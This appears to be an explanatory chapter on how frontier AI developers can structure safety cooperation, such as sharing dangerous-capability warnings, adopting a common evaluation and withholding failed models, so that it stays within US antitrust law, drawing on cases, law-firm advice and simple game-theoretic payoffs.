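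## How should a safety-focused actor plan around antitrust law?

Suppose four leading developers want to warn each other about dangerous capabilities they find in their models, adopt a common test for those capabilities, and hold back any model that fails. If they put all three commitments in one contract, a plaintiff could argue that the warnings and the test are means of enforcing a joint slowdown. The developers should therefore separate the commitments and decide for each one whether to go ahead, redesign it or wait for the government to act.

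### An order for planning

Law firms published a lot of advice on this in autumn 2026. An article on Mondaq tells companies to define a project narrowly, limit the sensitive information they exchange, keep making their own decisions, set rules for participation and governance, and check whether the project shuts anyone out. Such advice may be too cautious, because law firms want to win clients and a lawyer is more likely to be blamed for a lawsuit than for a safety project that never happened. But its main points follow from the cases.

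A safety-focused actor could put the steps in this order:

1. Ask whether one company can achieve the aim alone. If it can, there is no agreement to challenge. Holland & Knight point out, for example, that a developer can bring in embedded evaluators without coordinating with competitors.
2. If the aim needs several companies, choose the form of cooperation that restricts them least. A plaintiff can win by naming a milder alternative, so the companies should consider the alternatives first and record why they wouldn't work.
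3. Remove competitively sensitive information, such as prices, capacity, roadmaps and release dates. According to Singh, the Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be a violation even if nobody fixes a price.
4. Put an independent body between the companies. It can receive facts that rivals shouldn't see and pass on only what safety requires.
5. Keep membership and standards open, because a closed group can look like a boycott of the companies it leaves out.
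6. Leave each company the final decision on what to train and release. Companies can defend sharing evidence of a danger much more easily than agreeing how to respond to it.
7. Set an end date. A restriction that outlasts its reason is hard to justify, and a shorter one does customers less harm.
8. Ask the agencies for a review before acting. The Justice Department reviews only proposed conduct, and it needs a finished design to judge.

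These steps don't replace a lawyer, since whether an arrangement is lawful depends on its facts.

### Sharing findings: go ahead

The four developers have a good reason to share their findings through a private channel instead of each publishing its own, because a published method for bypassing a model's safeguards also helps attackers.

A warning has to describe the dangerous behaviour, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, but it doesn't need the dates of the model's training run or planned release. The developers can leave fields for those dates off the warning form, so that an engineer in a hurry doesn't fill them in.

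Findings about unreleased models are harder to share safely because they reveal a developer's progress. Felstead wrote in Lawfare in March 2026 that cooperation involving such models may face greater antitrust uncertainty. An independent body could remove the developer's name, but in a group of four, each of the other members would still have a one-in-three chance of guessing the sender. The body could instead send members the test that exposed the danger, without the score, so that they could run it on their own models.

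The developers should also offer warnings to companies outside the group, provided those companies can keep them secret. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, start-ups and smaller companies are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. A company that never hears about a flaw can't fix it, and may complain that its rivals shut it out.

With these changes, the four can start sharing findings about released models now. They can ask the Justice Department to review the channel for unreleased models before they open it.

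### The common test: redesign it first

Customers can't easily compare four models if each developer uses a different test, and a common test requires some agreement. But in *Allied Tube*, the electrical conduit case, the Supreme Court called agreement on a product standard "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products" (quoted in O'Keefe 2021, *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*). The Court went on to say that safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgment and set through a procedure that prevents members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

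Suppose the four plan to write the test themselves by majority vote and charge newcomers $5 million to take it. Three of them could choose a pass mark that suits their own models, and the fee would keep out small companies. They should instead hand the test to a body in which customers, smaller developers and independent experts can outvote them. The body should charge only what a test costs to run, let developers appeal a failed result, and review the test every year as models change.

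The body can publish the results, but it shouldn't order anyone to act on them. Once the developers have made these changes, they can adopt the test. Each developer should also keep its own tests, in case the common one misses something.

### Holding back models: act alone and wait for the government

The four can exchange warnings and run the common test regardless of what each does with a model that fails, so their joint promise to hold models back is hard to defend as an ancillary restraint. They should drop the promise until Congress or a federal official protects them.

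In the meantime, each developer can adopt its own rule against releasing a model that fails. It should choose its own threshold, record its own reasons and stay free to change the rule. If all four announced identical rules on the same morning, the subscribers' lawyers could use that as evidence of an agreement.

The wait could be long. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* describes the defence bill's exemption as covering shared data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. That would help companies warn each other, but not jointly decide to withhold a model. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that federal proposals for pre-release testing and for powers to suspend dangerous systems have not yet become law.

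State law offers a partial substitute for an agreement between rivals. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer put its rule on failed models in that framework, the state could penalise it for breaking the rule. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a large developer, and the developer can amend its framework.

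### Could the engineers refuse instead?

O'Keefe suggests another route to a shared refusal. A professional body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, would forbid its members to build unsafe AI. He reads the Supreme Court's decisions on the professions as allowing the rule of reason for a restriction that meets three conditions:

- A professional body issues it.
- It does not directly affect prices or the level of output.
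- It tries to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing less than the professionals they hire.

AI engineers know more than their clients about whether a model is safe, so the code could protect clients. O'Keefe says the danger to the wider public is not the relevant market failure, because the code has to benefit consumers.

Engineers already have rules like this. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers decided that a computer engineer could not write software that understated the pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to an engineering ethics rule apart from the case about competitive bidding.

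His closest precedent is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). The association's code told doctors not to associate professionally with anyone who didn't practise scientifically, and the association applied this to chiropractors. A federal appeals court refused to use the per se rule because the doctors' concern for their patients raised delicate and novel questions. But a trial judge still found an illegal boycott in 1987, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in 1990.

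O'Keefe claims only that the rule of reason arguably applies, not that the code would be lawful. A rule against releasing failed models would also be a difficult fit, because delaying a product affects output. O'Keefe answers that refusing to make something at all doesn't raise its price for the producers' benefit, but that is less convincing if the developers keep selling older models during the delay. The engineers would also have to write the code themselves, because a court could treat a code written by the four developers as an agreement between the companies.

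### Why the safest legal design may not stop the race

The redesigned programme is legally safer because it leaves out features that would have made it more effective. In its June essay, quoted by Felstead, Anthropic said a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It also said each developer should be able to verify that the others had stopped.

| Legally safer choice | What the developers lose |
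|---|---|
| Any member can leave at any time | A member can leave just when its own model fails |
| Each company decides alone what to release | Its rivals can't hold it to a promise |
| Members don't exchange roadmaps | They can't tell whether a rival is about to race ahead |
| An independent body handles contact | Engineers exchange less technical detail |

In the earlier two-player game, each developer gained 1 point by racing, whatever its rival did, so an expected penalty above 1 was enough to stop it. Suppose a developer that releases a failed model loses 2 points' worth of customers and reputation if people find out, which happens only 40% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.8, so the developer races. If the testing body publishes every result, the expected penalty rises to 2 and the developer holds back.

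Publishing results therefore recovers some of the lost enforcement without a joint promise to withhold anything. But if customers care less, so that the damage to the developer's reputation is only 0.5, the developer will release the model even though everyone knows about the failure.

Publication also reveals little about unfinished training runs. In the milder version of the game, where the payoff for cheating is 2.5, a developer should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If it can't see the rival's plans, it might put the chance at one-half and race.

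The legally safe design can therefore discourage the release of dangerous models, but it can do much less to slow training. An actor who mainly worries about dangers during training would do better to push for legislation than to add informal promises, which would increase the legal risk and still be too weak to stop a determined rival.

### How records and statements become evidence

Subscribers who sue can demand a company's emails, chat messages and meeting notes. Legal privilege protects a request for legal advice, but copying a lawyer into a business discussion doesn't usually protect it. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records, and a court can punish it for deleting them.

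The developers should therefore prepare an agenda for each meeting, have an antitrust lawyer present and keep accurate minutes that explain the safety reason for each exchange. If someone mentions a release date, the others should object and leave if the discussion continues. A lawyer's presence won't help if they stay and compare release schedules.

Public statements need similar care. A company that says "We will not release a model that fails this test" is describing its own decision. But Felstead reports that Anthropic said in its June essay that it expected to slow down or pause if its closest rivals verifiably did too. A plaintiff could present that conditional statement as an offer to competitors. A developer can make the same point to Congress with much less risk.

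### What lawyers and agencies can't promise

A company that gets good legal advice can still be sued, though the advice can help it win. Felstead thinks the immediate question for a developer's top lawyer is whether the company wants to spend years in court, even if it might eventually win.

Agency approval has limits too. A new agency head may take a different view of a project. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division stepped down in February 2026 and that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July. It also says that California's new law against monopolisation will create a separate basis for enforcement from 2027. The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* reports that state attorneys general have publicly disagreed with federal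 enforcers in several recent merger cases.

Foreign enforcers may need less evidence. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that European officials believe they can pursue collusion through pricing software without proving a formal agreement, by showing a concerted practice or an exchange of information. In February the British competition authority opened an investigation into large hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider. The developers' independent body would protect them only if, in practice, it kept each developer's information from the others.

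Developers may hope that officials will not enforce antitrust law against them, for the sake of national security. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020) examines twelve American episodes in which security affected antitrust enforcement. When security and economic considerations conflicted, the government gave increasing weight to economics over time, and the president played an important role in settling the conflict.

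A researcher found only one case in which the US government used antitrust law to pursue an unrelated security aim. The government sued the United Fruit Company for economic reasons, then suspended the case for foreign policy reasons. It revived the case in the 1950s, when events in Guatemala gave it a reason to appear unfriendly to the company.

O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the report, warns that much is uncertain because there are so few cases. Still, those cases give developers little reason to rely on a security argument, especially under a president who opposes a slowdown. A private plaintiff could sue regardless of the president's view.

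### What companies, funders, evaluators and officials can do

**A company** can start with steps that need no agreement with rivals, such as giving evaluators access, publishing its release rule and fixing its own models. It can also ask for a business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion on anything it wants to do with rivals.

**A funder** can pay for tests that anyone may use, and for evaluators who would otherwise depend on developers' fees. Felstead notes that the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund already supports independent research. But a funder shouldn't collect developers' promises to pause. If it offered each developer a grant for pausing and told each that the others had been asked, it would resemble the cinema operator in *Interstate Circuit* and could be liable itself.

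**An evaluator** can check developers' claims without becoming a channel for coordination between them. The hotel software cases suggest that it should keep each client's data separate. It should also publish test results to everyone at once and avoid collecting release dates it doesn't need. It can report that a model failed, but it shouldn't tell the other developers to stop work.

**An official** can help developers get faster answers from the antitrust agencies and make their commitments binding. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey asked for "prompt (!)" responses to requests for review, which the agencies could provide without a new law. Binding rules are harder to establish. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes industry bodies that enforce their rules by controlling membership, certification and market access, and identifies antitrust law as the main constraint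 on them. These powers could also let established companies shut out a rival. An article in Lawfare recommends federally supervised bodies like the one that oversees American brokers. If Congress created such a body for AI and expressly protected its rules from antitrust suits, the four developers could ask it to require every developer to hold back models that fail the test.
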